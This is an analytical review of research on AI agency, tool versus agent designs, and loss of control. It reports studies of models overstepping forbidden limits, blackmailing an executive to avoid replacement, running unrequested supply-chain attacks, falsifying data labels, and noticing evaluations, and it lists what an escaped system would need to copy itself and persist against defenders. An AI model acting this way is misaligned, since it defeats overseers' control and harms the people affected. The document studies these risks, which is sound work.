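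This is a good answer to the problem of the coffee robot and its off switch, because a program that only describes how to deliver coffee has finished once it has given the description. But the calculation may itself be dangerous. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, written from the Singularity Institute's side, classes the proposal as a planning "oracle", a system that searches for plans and reports them. A plan that scores well on the chosen measure may have terrible side effects, and a short, friendly summary may leave them out. The user then has to catch them, but he asked the machine because he couldn't work out the plan himself.

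A newer proposal is meant to remove the planning as well. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose developing a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The researchers want the system to speed up scientific research, help people build more advanced AI safely, and act as a guardrail on AI agents.

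Bengio and colleagues compare a system without affordances to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but can't move. The comparison isn't exact, because a machine that answers questions affects the world through the people who believe its answers. An election forecast can change how people vote, for example, and a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. They propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive, but it makes the predictions less useful wherever publishing them changes the outcome.

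As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and block it if the probability was too high. Choosing the limit would be difficult because small risks add up. Suppose the guardrail allowed any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. An agent that took 100,000 actions just below that limit would cause about ten serious harms on average, even if the guardrail worked perfectly.

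Bengio and colleagues also expect their design to become safer with more computing power. Its training would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. They think present agents, by contrast, become more prone to deception as they grow more capable. They had not yet built the system when they made this argument, and its hardest requirement is that no hidden goals develop inside a system powerful enough to model people who have such goals.

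### Why advisers become agents

An AI system that only gives advice can still help a criminal. If it tells a thief how to get into a bank's computers, the thief can take every step himself, so misuse requires capability but not autonomy. Autonomy adds labour. A fraudster with a good adviser can deceive only as many people as he has time to write to, whereas an agent could write to many more without taking up his time.

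An adviser is also easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could ask a Scientist AI what to do next to achieve a goal, do it, report what happened and ask again. A short program could carry out the advice and report the results, which would make the adviser part of an agent without any retraining.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that people have strong reasons to let AI systems act without human approval. One is speed, because removing the human speeds up a fast system more than a slow one. Suppose a trading program takes one second to choose a trade and a human takes another second to approve it. Removing the human would make trading twice as fast. If the program were ten times faster, each trade would take 1.1 seconds with the human and 0.1 without, so removing the human would make trading 11 times as fast.

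The approval may also become a weaker safeguard. In "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern recounts that from around 2007 the humans increasingly lost games through their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square, and now mostly prepare openings. Feng and colleagues worry about a related problem at their level 4, where a bored user may approve whatever the agent proposes, and such a user provides little more protection than no user at all.

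Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, as well as faster. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, and an adviser that can't make these choices will learn less from the same resources. An agent can also give advice when acting wouldn't help, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best adviser. This argument is less convincing as a reason to expect danger. Choosing which photographs to study is technically an action, but a system can do it without a bank account or internet access. Language models also get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action in the world.

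*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend that it be made an agent. If a user asks for the best plan that uses the available resources, those resources include the AI system itself, and the best plan may be to put it in charge. The argument requires only that the system answer the question honestly, not that it have ambitions. The user can refuse, but may find it hard to justify the refusal to shareholders.

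Some writers doubt that developers can choose whether a capable system becomes an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the campaigning website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its developers want an agent. It also notes that companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. That demand is enough to make tool AI an unlikely default, even if training doesn't make systems more driven. Tool AI is still possible, because laws and liability keep people in charge of many jobs that a machine could do faster.

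### More trust for abler systems

Feng and colleagues are right that a developer can give a capable model little autonomy. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that developers generally won't. Redwood observes that people seldom give AI systems high-stakes work today, and check the output when mistakes would be costly, largely because the systems aren't good enough to trust with more. As the systems improve, Redwood predicts, companies will run more of them, with more access and less checking, because that will be productive.

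This is one of three mechanisms in Redwood's argument. The second is that more capable systems are more likely to be badly misaligned, to the point of strategically deceiving their developers. Redwood expects such systems to do more reasoning that people can't read, and to get more of their skill from training on long tasks, which it thinks makes misalignment more likely. The third is that a more capable system is better at sabotage, escape or gaining power if it tries. These effects multiply, so if a new model does twice as many jobs as the old one, is twice as likely to attempt something harmful in each, and its attempts are twice as likely to succeed, the expected number of harms rises eightfold.

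Redwood offers rough guesses of the total risk, assuming the company makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. It judges the risk from AI systems that make AI research three times faster to be about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of an AI takeover. The figure is 5 per cent for systems that make research ten times faster, and 25 per cent for systems that can just about replace the researchers. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain, and they can't replace measurements. But the reasoning behind the steep rise is sound if the three mechanisms increase together.

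The weakest part of the argument is the claim that companies will give more capable systems more access. A company decides how much access to give a system, and it can change that decision after a bad experience. Redwood's forecast depends partly on access being limited. Redwood expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high, partly because models will not yet have enough access to do much harm. The argument also leaves out ordinary blunders, which should become rarer as models improve. A company might therefore see fewer accidents each year and give its systems more access in good faith, but a good record on small, supervised jobs is weak evidence about how a system will behave on large, unsupervised ones.

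### Five models that lost their instructions

In ordinary use, skill, access and supervision often change together, so it is hard to tell which caused a failure. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept each model the same and changed its circumstances. The researchers, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, put five models through 1,800 runs in a simulated workplace, covering 16 kinds of work from sorting email to managing databases. Every task was legitimate, nobody tried to trick the model, and the model could always finish acceptably, even if that meant reporting a problem and waiting.

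The experiment varied three things independently. *Pressure* was a deadline or some other urgency added to the task. *Loss of limits* meant replacing the model's record of the conversation, partway through, with a summary that kept the goal but left out what the operator had forbidden. Real agents also summarise long conversations, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *Opportunity* was a tool that appeared after the model had done the permitted steps and would let it do the forbidden thing.

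In one task, the operator asked for a plan to restore the previous version of a failed online service. The model was told not to carry out the plan, and to wait for the person in charge if a trial run failed. The trial run failed, and a tool for changing the live service became available. When the summary of the task mentioned only the goal, the failed trial and the available version, a model called hy4-preview changed the live service immediately. When the summary also repeated the prohibition, the same model asked for permission.

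The first study tested five models on six kinds of work under all eight combinations of the three factors, with five runs of each setup, for a total of 1,200 runs. Ying and colleagues counted a run as loss of control if the model took an unauthorised action that succeeded in changing something in the simulated world. The table gives the share of such runs out of the 300 in each cell.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
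|---|---|---|
| Limits still visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits lost | 0% | 55% |

Pressure mattered much less. When the limits were missing and the forbidden action was available, it raised the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 per cent, though one model did slightly better under pressure.

The researchers then tried ten new kinds of work with all three factors present, and the models overstepped in 62 per cent of 250 runs. When they repeated the runs with the original limits visible throughout, the rate fell to zero. To check whether summarising itself was the problem, they took the four tasks with the highest rates and gave the models a summary that kept the limits. The models overstepped in none of 100 runs, compared with 87 per cent when the summary left the limits out.

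These comparisons show that a model's capability may reveal little about what it will do. The models in the repeated runs had the same skill, tools and deadline, and a few sentences of instructions made the difference between 62 per cent and none. A test of whether the models *could* change a live service would have given the same result in both cases. But the experiment doesn't test Redwood's argument, because it didn't compare weaker and stronger versions of a model.

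The definition guaranteed the two zeros in the table's left-hand column, since a model can't take a forbidden action that isn't available. The zeros are therefore less informative than they look, but they illustrate why access matters. Removing the tool prevents the action even if the model retains none of its rules.

The 9.33 per cent deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because the models could see the rules they broke in those 28 runs. The paper's figures for individual tasks imply that all 28 came from a single task, in which the model had to recover a missing file using only its own lab's resources, and report that it was blocked if the permitted checks failed. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 fetched the file from outside in 28 of their 30 runs with the rules visible. Visible limits therefore worked almost perfectly in 15 tasks but hardly at all for these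 three models in the other, and the published figures don't explain why.

The 55 and 62 per cent rates are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in practice. Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so the experiment shows what happens after an agent loses them but not how often an ordinary summary would drop them. The simulation also let the forbidden action succeed, whereas a real company could refuse an agent the necessary password. Bouke recommends separating the chance that an agent attempts something out of scope from the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. But in 20 of the 22 real incidents that Bouke examined, the surroundings allowed the effect.

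"Loss of control" is also a strong term for some of what the researchers counted. Deleting three emails without permission counts the same as permanently destroying a company's records, and the operator could easily have switched the agent off in either case. The definition is close to the one safety engineers use, and very far from a situation in which nobody can regain control. Most of these models weren't defying anyone either, since a new employee given the same incomplete summary might well have restored the service too.

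But a cautious employee might have asked first, and the models differed widely in how cautious they were. When the instructions left out the limits in the ten new kinds of work, hy4-preview avoided overstepping in 70 per cent of its runs and MiniMax M2.7 in only 8 per cent. In a task about online abuse, hy4-preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash both drafted a recommendation to suspend five accounts. Hy4-preview then asked the policy lead to approve it, while DeepSeek suspended the accounts. Both models had the same tool and the same incomplete instructions, so neither access nor supervision can explain the difference.

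## Can an AI system have intent, and can intent be measured?

If DeepSeek V4 Flash and hy4-preview had been employees, their manager could have said that one suspended the five accounts because she wanted to get the job done, and the other asked first because she wanted to stay within her authority. Whether this explains a machine's behavior depends on what "wanted" means, and people who argue about dangerous AI use such words in at least three senses.

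The most demanding sense of intent is malice, which requires a being that wants to hurt somebody and understands what hurting is. A less demanding sense is a represented goal, which is something inside the system that stands for an outcome and guides its choice of actions, as the stored destination does in a car's navigation system. The least demanding sense, used for the locksmith, is a stable pattern of behaviour that is best explained by a goal.

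The least demanding sense of intent is enough for a farmer who keeps losing hens. Patching a hole in the henhouse will keep the rain out, but he should expect a fox to make another hole by the end of the week. He can predict this without knowing whether the fox bears the hens any ill will or has anything like a mental picture of a hen.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on predictions of this kind. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described three ways to predict what a thing will do. An observer can use physics, assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do, or treat it as an agent with beliefs and desires and ask what a rational agent would do in its place. Most people use the second method with an alarm clock. The third works better for a chess program. Hardly anyone can predict its next move from its code, but a decent player can often do so by assuming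 that the program wants to win and has noticed her undefended queen. Dennett thought that a system really does have beliefs and desires if this third method predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

Many philosophers find this too generous, because even a thermostat then "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case. But nobody needs to mention its desires, since "it turns the heating on below 20" predicts everything it does. Talk of goals is useful only when it predicts behaviour that a short description of the mechanism would not.

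### What the agent would do if it already had the result

Dennett's method gives no way to tell which of an action's results an agent was aiming at. Ward and colleagues offer a formal answer in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, an agent intends a result of its action if another action would have served the agent at least as well, had that result been guaranteed either way.

Suppose a man opens his bedroom window on a hot night, on a street with heavy traffic. He values a cool room at 5, the noise at −2, and getting out of bed at −1. Opening the window gives him 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 and staying in bed gives him 0, so he gets up. If the room were going to cool down anyway, staying in bed would give him 5, and he would stay there. He therefore opens the window in order to cool the room. If the noise were going to come in anyway, staying in bed would give him −2, and he would still get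 up. He therefore doesn't intend to let the noise in, although he knows that opening the window will do so.

The definition doesn't mention consciousness, so Ward and colleagues can apply it to language models and to agents that learn from rewards. However, the tester must know what the agent values or infer it from behaviour, and the result can depend on which alternative actions the tester considers. The definition still suggests a practical test. If a model threatens someone to avoid being replaced, it should stop once the replacement is cancelled for a reason unrelated to the threat, and if it continues, it had a different goal.

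A goal-like pattern in a system's behavior is enough for judging a threat, because operators can use it to predict what the system will probably do next and what might stop it. A critic who reserves "intent" for malice would object to using the word for such a pattern. The critic might point out that a car whose accelerator sticks doesn't intend to crash, and that talking as if it did frightens the public and shifts the blame from the manufacturer to the car. The critic is right that the blame stays with the people who built and sold the system. But a car with a faulty accelerator doesn't look for another way to speed up when the driver switches off the engine. If an AI system looks for another way to continue when its operators try to stop it, they need different precautions, whether or not they call the pattern intent.

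The critic's better objection is that the word "intent" can lead to bad predictions. People's characters are fairly consistent, so a man who blackmails a colleague is probably untrustworthy in other ways. But a model that blackmails someone in one scenario may behave ethically in the next, so testers have to find out how far each pattern of behaviour extends. If researchers could find a goal represented inside the system, they would have a basis for predicting its behaviour in untested situations.

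### How to test a propensity

To find out how honest people are in a town, a psychologist can leave 100 wallets on the pavement and count how many come back. If 70 do, she has measured a propensity under particular conditions, but she doesn't know why people kept the other 30. So she leaves more wallets, some with no cash, some with no address, and some in front of a police station. If people keep the wallets without cash just as often, greed is a poor explanation and laziness may be a better one.

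Researchers test AI models in much the same way. They write a scenario that contains a temptation, run it many times (because the same model can respond differently to the same text), and count how often the model acts on it. Then they change one thing at a time. For example, they can remove the motive, forbid the act or add an honest way out. AISI was still developing methods for this in April 2026, when it published work on when and why models act against their users' intentions.

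The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, June 2025), which tested 16 models from several companies. In its main scenario, a model handled email for a fictional firm and was instructed to advance American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that the firm was changing its aims, and that an executive planned to replace the model at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the executive in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

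When Lynch and colleagues removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the firm's, harmful behaviour fell sharply in all the models. Either the threat or the conflict alone was enough to produce some harmful behaviour. Instructions not to endanger people or misuse personal information made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This may mean that staged tests understate how often a model would misbehave in a real situation. However, the researchers didn't control what the model believed in each run. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove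 that the model's belief changed its behaviour.

### Was the blackmail scenario rigged?

Critics say that Anthropic built the scenario to produce blackmail, and to a large extent they are right. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they deliberately gave the models few options and forced a choice between failure and harm. They also warned that putting the affair and the replacement so close together might have made blackmail look like the expected move.

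Crash tests are also staged, and they still show what happens to the passengers if a car hits something, but not how often drivers hit things. Similarly, the 96 per cent is the rate of attempted blackmail among models already in the kind of situation the test sets up. If one deployment in a million put a model in such a situation, a model with that rate would attempt blackmail about ten times in ten million deployments. Anthropic wrote at the time that it knew of no real cases, in a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints.

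A more serious objection is that the models may have been completing a story. Language models have been trained on many thrillers, where an email about an affair is likely to be used for blackmail. If that explains the behaviour, the models' goal was to continue the story as expected, not to avoid replacement. Removing the threat of replacement doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because blackmail would be less likely without it under either one. A better test would hide the affair among thousands of ordinary emails and give the model an honest way to object. *SysAdmin* came closer to that, since its models could always succeed honestly. Threats of termination did not make them seek power more often overall.

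It makes little difference to the executive whether a model threatens him to save itself or because it is playing a role. The reason matters more to anyone who has to predict when a model will next make a threat. A model that plays roles would be dangerous mainly in situations that resemble fiction, while one that avoids replacement would be dangerous whenever its operators planned to replace it.

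### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Anthropic went beyond counting instances of harmful behaviour and wrote that the behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues object to claims of this kind. The twelve researchers, all at AISI, examined research on "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach human language to apes.

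The most famous of those apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language. She once signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan, and admirers concluded she had invented a name for it. She may instead have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach another chimpanzee, Nim, to sign, and at first believed Nim was producing sentences. When Terrace studied the films in 1979, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made, usually to get something he wanted.

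Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to avoid three faults they see in the ape research. The scientists attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and had no strong theory of what they were testing. The first criticism fits Anthropic's phrase about deliberate reasoning very well, because 96 threats in 100 runs don't show what produced them. The criticism about theory is also fair, since nothing in the study explains why one model's rate was 80 per cent and another's 96.

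The charge of relying on anecdotes is less damaging to this study. Terrace had to review films of one chimpanzee, whereas Lynch and colleagues ran the same scenario a hundred times per model and included versions without the supposed motive. Anyone with access to those models can repeat the experiment.

Defenders of such research can also object to the comparison because the ape researchers wanted to know what was going on in the animal's mind, while someone assessing a threat mostly wants to know what the system will do. If Nim was only imitating his teachers, he didn't have language and the claim about him was false, whereas a model that only imitates a blackmailer has still sent the threat. This is a good defense of the counts, but it doesn't support the claim about strategic reasoning.

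Unlike a chimpanzee, a model also writes out some of its reasoning. That text is useful evidence, but it may not accurately describe what caused the action. The same doubt applies to the recorded reasoning of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### "Weakly plausible" is not a probability

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025, including Anthropic's blackmail study. They looked for eight properties that theorists think a system would need before people lost control of it. They define losing control of a system as its developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer it.

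Three of the researchers independently scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Good evidence that a system has a property makes the property "highly plausible", and limited evidence makes it "weakly plausible". Evidence against the property makes it "implausible", in the same two grades. Very poor or contradictory evidence makes it "speculative". The table also shows how the verdicts would change with stricter or more generous scoring.

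| Property | Assessments | Verdict | If stricter | If more generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
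| Exploiting flaws in its rewards | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Awareness of its own situation | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The overall verdict on loss of control was also "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues insist that this grades the evidence and does not estimate how likely loss of control is. "Weakly plausible" therefore does not mean "unlikely". A doctor with a blurred X-ray has weak evidence that a bone is broken, but the chance of a break may still be 80 per cent.

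None of the studies got the top score for how well its findings hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because the most realistic way to learn whether a system would escape and copy itself is to give it a real chance to do so. If they are right, a regulator who waits for highly realistic evidence of such properties will get it only from an accident.

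Uuk and colleagues' assessment of the blackmail study supports both sides of the argument about rigging. The study scored highest of the three they considered as evidence of agency. It did worse as evidence of self-preservation, because the scenario made harm the only way for the model to keep its goal and because some models reasoned about the firm's good rather than their own. Uuk and colleagues conclude that role-playing or obedience to instructions could still explain the behavior. They also cite the ape comparison as a warning.

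The review has its own weaknesses. The researchers chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since they rated the evidence as weak even in a selection tilted towards alarming findings. That is true of the quality of the evidence, but the selection could still make the evidence look more one-sided than it is. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

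More importantly for the question of intent, Uuk and colleagues explain that their review focuses mostly on capabilities because research on propensities is sparse. We can therefore learn little from their verdict about how often a system that could deceive or preserve itself would do so.

### An attack that nobody requested

The newer test of GPT-6 Astra deals more directly with propensity. AISI based it on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the model encountered, so it could not reach any real system.

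In some runs, Astra attacked software on the simulated internet instead of the exercise's target. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder corrupts a program that the real target relies on. The model invented identities, won the trust of simulated developers with harmless contributions, and then offered them malicious code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off one of Astra's usual safeguards, the cyber classifiers that are meant to block this sort of activity.

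On its own, the 29.2 per cent rate reflects a combination of intent and ability. A model completes an attack only if it attempts one and succeeds, so the rate is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Very different models could produce the same published rates, as these invented figures show.

| | Attempts | Attempts that succeed | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
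| **Only ability differs** | | | |
| Astra | 35% | 83.4% | 29.2% |
| Sol | 35% | 18% | 6.3% |
| **Only propensity differs** | | | |
| Astra | 32.4% | 90% | 29.2% |
| Sol | 7% | 90% | 6.3% |

If Sol and Astra differed only in ability, Sol would be just as inclined to attack but worse at it. A difference only in propensity would mean that something about Astra's training had made it more willing to attack.

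Astra is the better hacker. AISI later ordered both models to take over a well-protected simulated company network, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Like the tests of Mythos, those runs measured only capability. But ability probably doesn't fully explain the supply-chain result. AISI found that Astra also took various unsanctioned actions more often than the older models, and some of these, such as posting comments from fake accounts, require little technical skill. Counting every run in which a model began an attack, whether or not it finished, would separate ability from intent much better.

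The instructions had a very large effect. In earlier AISI results reported in OpenAI's launch document, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't say whether using the internet was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra was equally capable in both sets of runs, so nearly all of the difference must come from what it was inclined to do. AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so the 12 per cent and the later 29.2 per cent shouldn't be treated as two measurements of the same thing.

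That drop is hard to reconcile with malice, since a clearer instruction wouldn't deter someone who wanted to hurt the developers. A better explanation is that Astra was trying to complete the exercise and interpreted the exercise's limits loosely. It tried to ask for permission in 81 per cent of cases, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra justified some attacks by claiming they were harmless or nobody had forbidden them. People make the same excuses for things they have already decided to do, but the similarity doesn't show that the same process occurred in the model.

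The main doubt about the result is that Astra may have attacked only because it realised that the developers were simulated. In its reasoning, it often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The result would be much less worrying if Astra always held back from attacking real targets. But OpenAI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that attacks only what it believes is simulated could therefore attack real targets by mistake.

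The two models ranked in the opposite order on a different test. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, gave them a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. So neither model is consistently worse behaved, and a propensity measured on one task may be a poor guide to behavior on another.

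Apollo itself drew almost no conclusion from Astra's low rate. At the two levels of reasoning effort Apollo reported, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41 and 51 per cent of samples. Uuk and colleagues doubted whether models are aware of their own situation, based on systems from mid-2025, and these figures also suggest that those doubts are already out of date.

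## If a system escaped control, what would it need to do serious harm?

If Astra's supply-chain attacks had been real, they could have done damage within hours. But the model would still have depended on computers whose owners could switch it off. To keep doing harm after being switched off, it would have needed other computers to run on.

An escaped prisoner has a similar problem. Once he is over the wall he is out of the governor's control, but by nightfall he needs a bed, some money and papers that will satisfy a policeman, and he has to keep them while people search for him. An AI system that left its developer's computers would need much the same things:

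- computing power, because a model does nothing unless a machine runs it;
- money, or a way to get computing power without paying;
- access to the accounts, networks and equipment through which it could do damage;
- persistence, the ability to keep running while people try to find and remove it;
- a way to turn digital actions into physical or political effects while people resist.

Some harms require much less than this. An agent that already has the password can wipe a company's records in a minute, without money or a hiding place. Knight Capital's trading software caused the firm enormous losses without escaping. The full list applies to harm that continues after people notice it and start to fight back.

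### Somewhere to run

AISI's *RepliBench* tests whether a model could copy itself across the internet without human help. AISI divides this into four abilities: getting hold of the model's own weights (the numbers adjusted during training), obtaining money or computing power for new copies, installing itself on other machines, and keeping access to them without coming back under human control. AISI runs the 20 groups of tasks in an isolated environment, simulating outside services where possible.

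None of the first seven models could do everything. The best had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when AISI used the hardest versions. However, AISI was measuring the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is about half for a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time. That measure is fair if failure has no consequences, but it overstates a model's chances if the first failed attempt sets off an alarm.

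The models were good at using the websites of companies that rent out computers and at handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they all failed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching photograph of an identity card. AISI concluded that models would have great difficulty using the ordinary financial system without human help, but it expected better image generators to make the identity check easier to pass.

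According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 groups. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

AISI warns that the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and that a real system would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing, so the 60 per cent figure isn't a model's chance of copying itself across the internet. It thought the models it had tested were unlikely to manage this in real conditions. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access. That kind of weakness is easy to miss in an average. A model that scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 per cent on four stages averages 70 per cent but would complete all four only about 7 per cent of the time.

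*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a test in which models had to break into prepared machines and run working copies of themselves there. Several models broke in much more often than they got a working copy running. The blog Live in the Future points out that the machines were undefended and had flaws a competent administrator would have fixed.

AISI's two publications give different impressions of whether models would try to escape. *RepliBench* cites laboratory experiments in which models tried to copy themselves out of human control, and suggests that a lack of ability may be holding models back more than a lack of motive. The later report says there is no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Both can be true, because the experiments put models in situations where escaping would serve their goal, and such situations may be rare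 in ordinary use.

### While people resist

Making a copy is much easier than keeping it running. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers, but nobody in the study was trying to find the copies.

The number of copies could greatly affect whether defenders find them all. If defenders have a 90 per cent chance of finding any particular copy within a week, they would find all of three copies 73 per cent of the time, but almost never all of a hundred. This calculation overstates the AI system's chance of keeping a copy hidden, because it assumes that each search is independent. When investigators find one copy, they learn how it pays its bills and which flaw it used to get in, and they can look for the same signs elsewhere.

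A system without a body also has to act through connected machines or through people. AISI reports that companies increasingly entrust agents with transfers of cryptocurrency and other assets, so some agents already have direct access to money. It also found that larger models are more persuasive in political conversations, and that training a model specifically to persuade increases its persuasiveness more than making it larger does.

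But changing opinions in a survey falls far short of gaining political power. In another AISI experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot became as well informed as people who searched the internet. Neither result shows whether an agent could persuade an engineer to open a valve. This may be possible, since criminals do persuade strangers to send money, but an engineer has colleagues and procedures that a lonely victim of fraud may lack.

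### Deviation, bounded and strict

Because so much depends on how hard a system is to stop, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, grade loss of control by both the severity of the harm and the difficulty of interrupting it. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate an economic cost. They propose three degrees:

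| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can stop easily and cheaply | A coding agent deletes a company's live database after its user told it to change nothing |
| Bounded | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | A system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and it resists removal while staff disconnect it |
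| Strict | Maximum damage that nobody can ever contain | Humanity becomes extinct |

The deleted database is a real case, and the other two examples are hypothetical. The agent that deleted the database needed only the access it already had. The system in the infrastructure scenario would also need persistence, because without it the result would be a costly disruption lasting a few hours, not a national emergency.

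Stix and colleagues place the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. The figure is the inflation-adjusted threshold at which the American government treats a cyberattack on data as a national event. An agent that leaves its test environment for an afternoon and does little damage has therefore only deviated. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. The researchers conclude that people should reserve "loss of control" for bounded and strict cases.

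That conclusion relies too much on what people choose to write about. People who write scenarios about losing control of AI naturally choose disasters over incidents like a deleted database. The scale also has a practical weakness. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, so the scale can't distinguish a brief disaster from a nuisance that lasts for years, although the two would call for very different preparations. The three names are still useful because they make it harder to cite a deleted database as evidence that people have permanently lost control.

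### Power that people can withhold

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that talk of superintelligence confuses capability with power. They say humans owe their power more to their tools than to raw intelligence. A brilliant general without an army is no threat to the neighbouring country. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people can keep a very capable AI system harmless by denying it the means to act, even if they are unsure what it is trying to do.

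Companies can use methods familiar from other technologies, such as monitoring a system, auditing its work and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They can also apply the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. Stix and colleagues are much more worried about loss of control, but they recommend the same principle, partly because researchers don't yet agree on which capabilities and propensities would be dangerous.

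Companies may give that power away to keep up with competitors. Suppose two freight firms use agents to negotiate contracts. One requires a manager to approve each contract, which takes an hour, while the other lets its agent sign immediately. If customers prefer the faster firm, the slower one will be tempted to drop the approval. Each firm would have a sensible commercial reason to give its agent more power, even if the agent never sought it. Bengio and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to make companies cut safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, and Stix and colleagues expect it to bring AI into higher-stakes work.

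A capable system might also acquire power that people tried to withhold. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more permissions. A system good at finding software flaws could get access that nobody granted it. Capability is still different from power, and how much power a system could gain in these ways depends on the people and software in its way.

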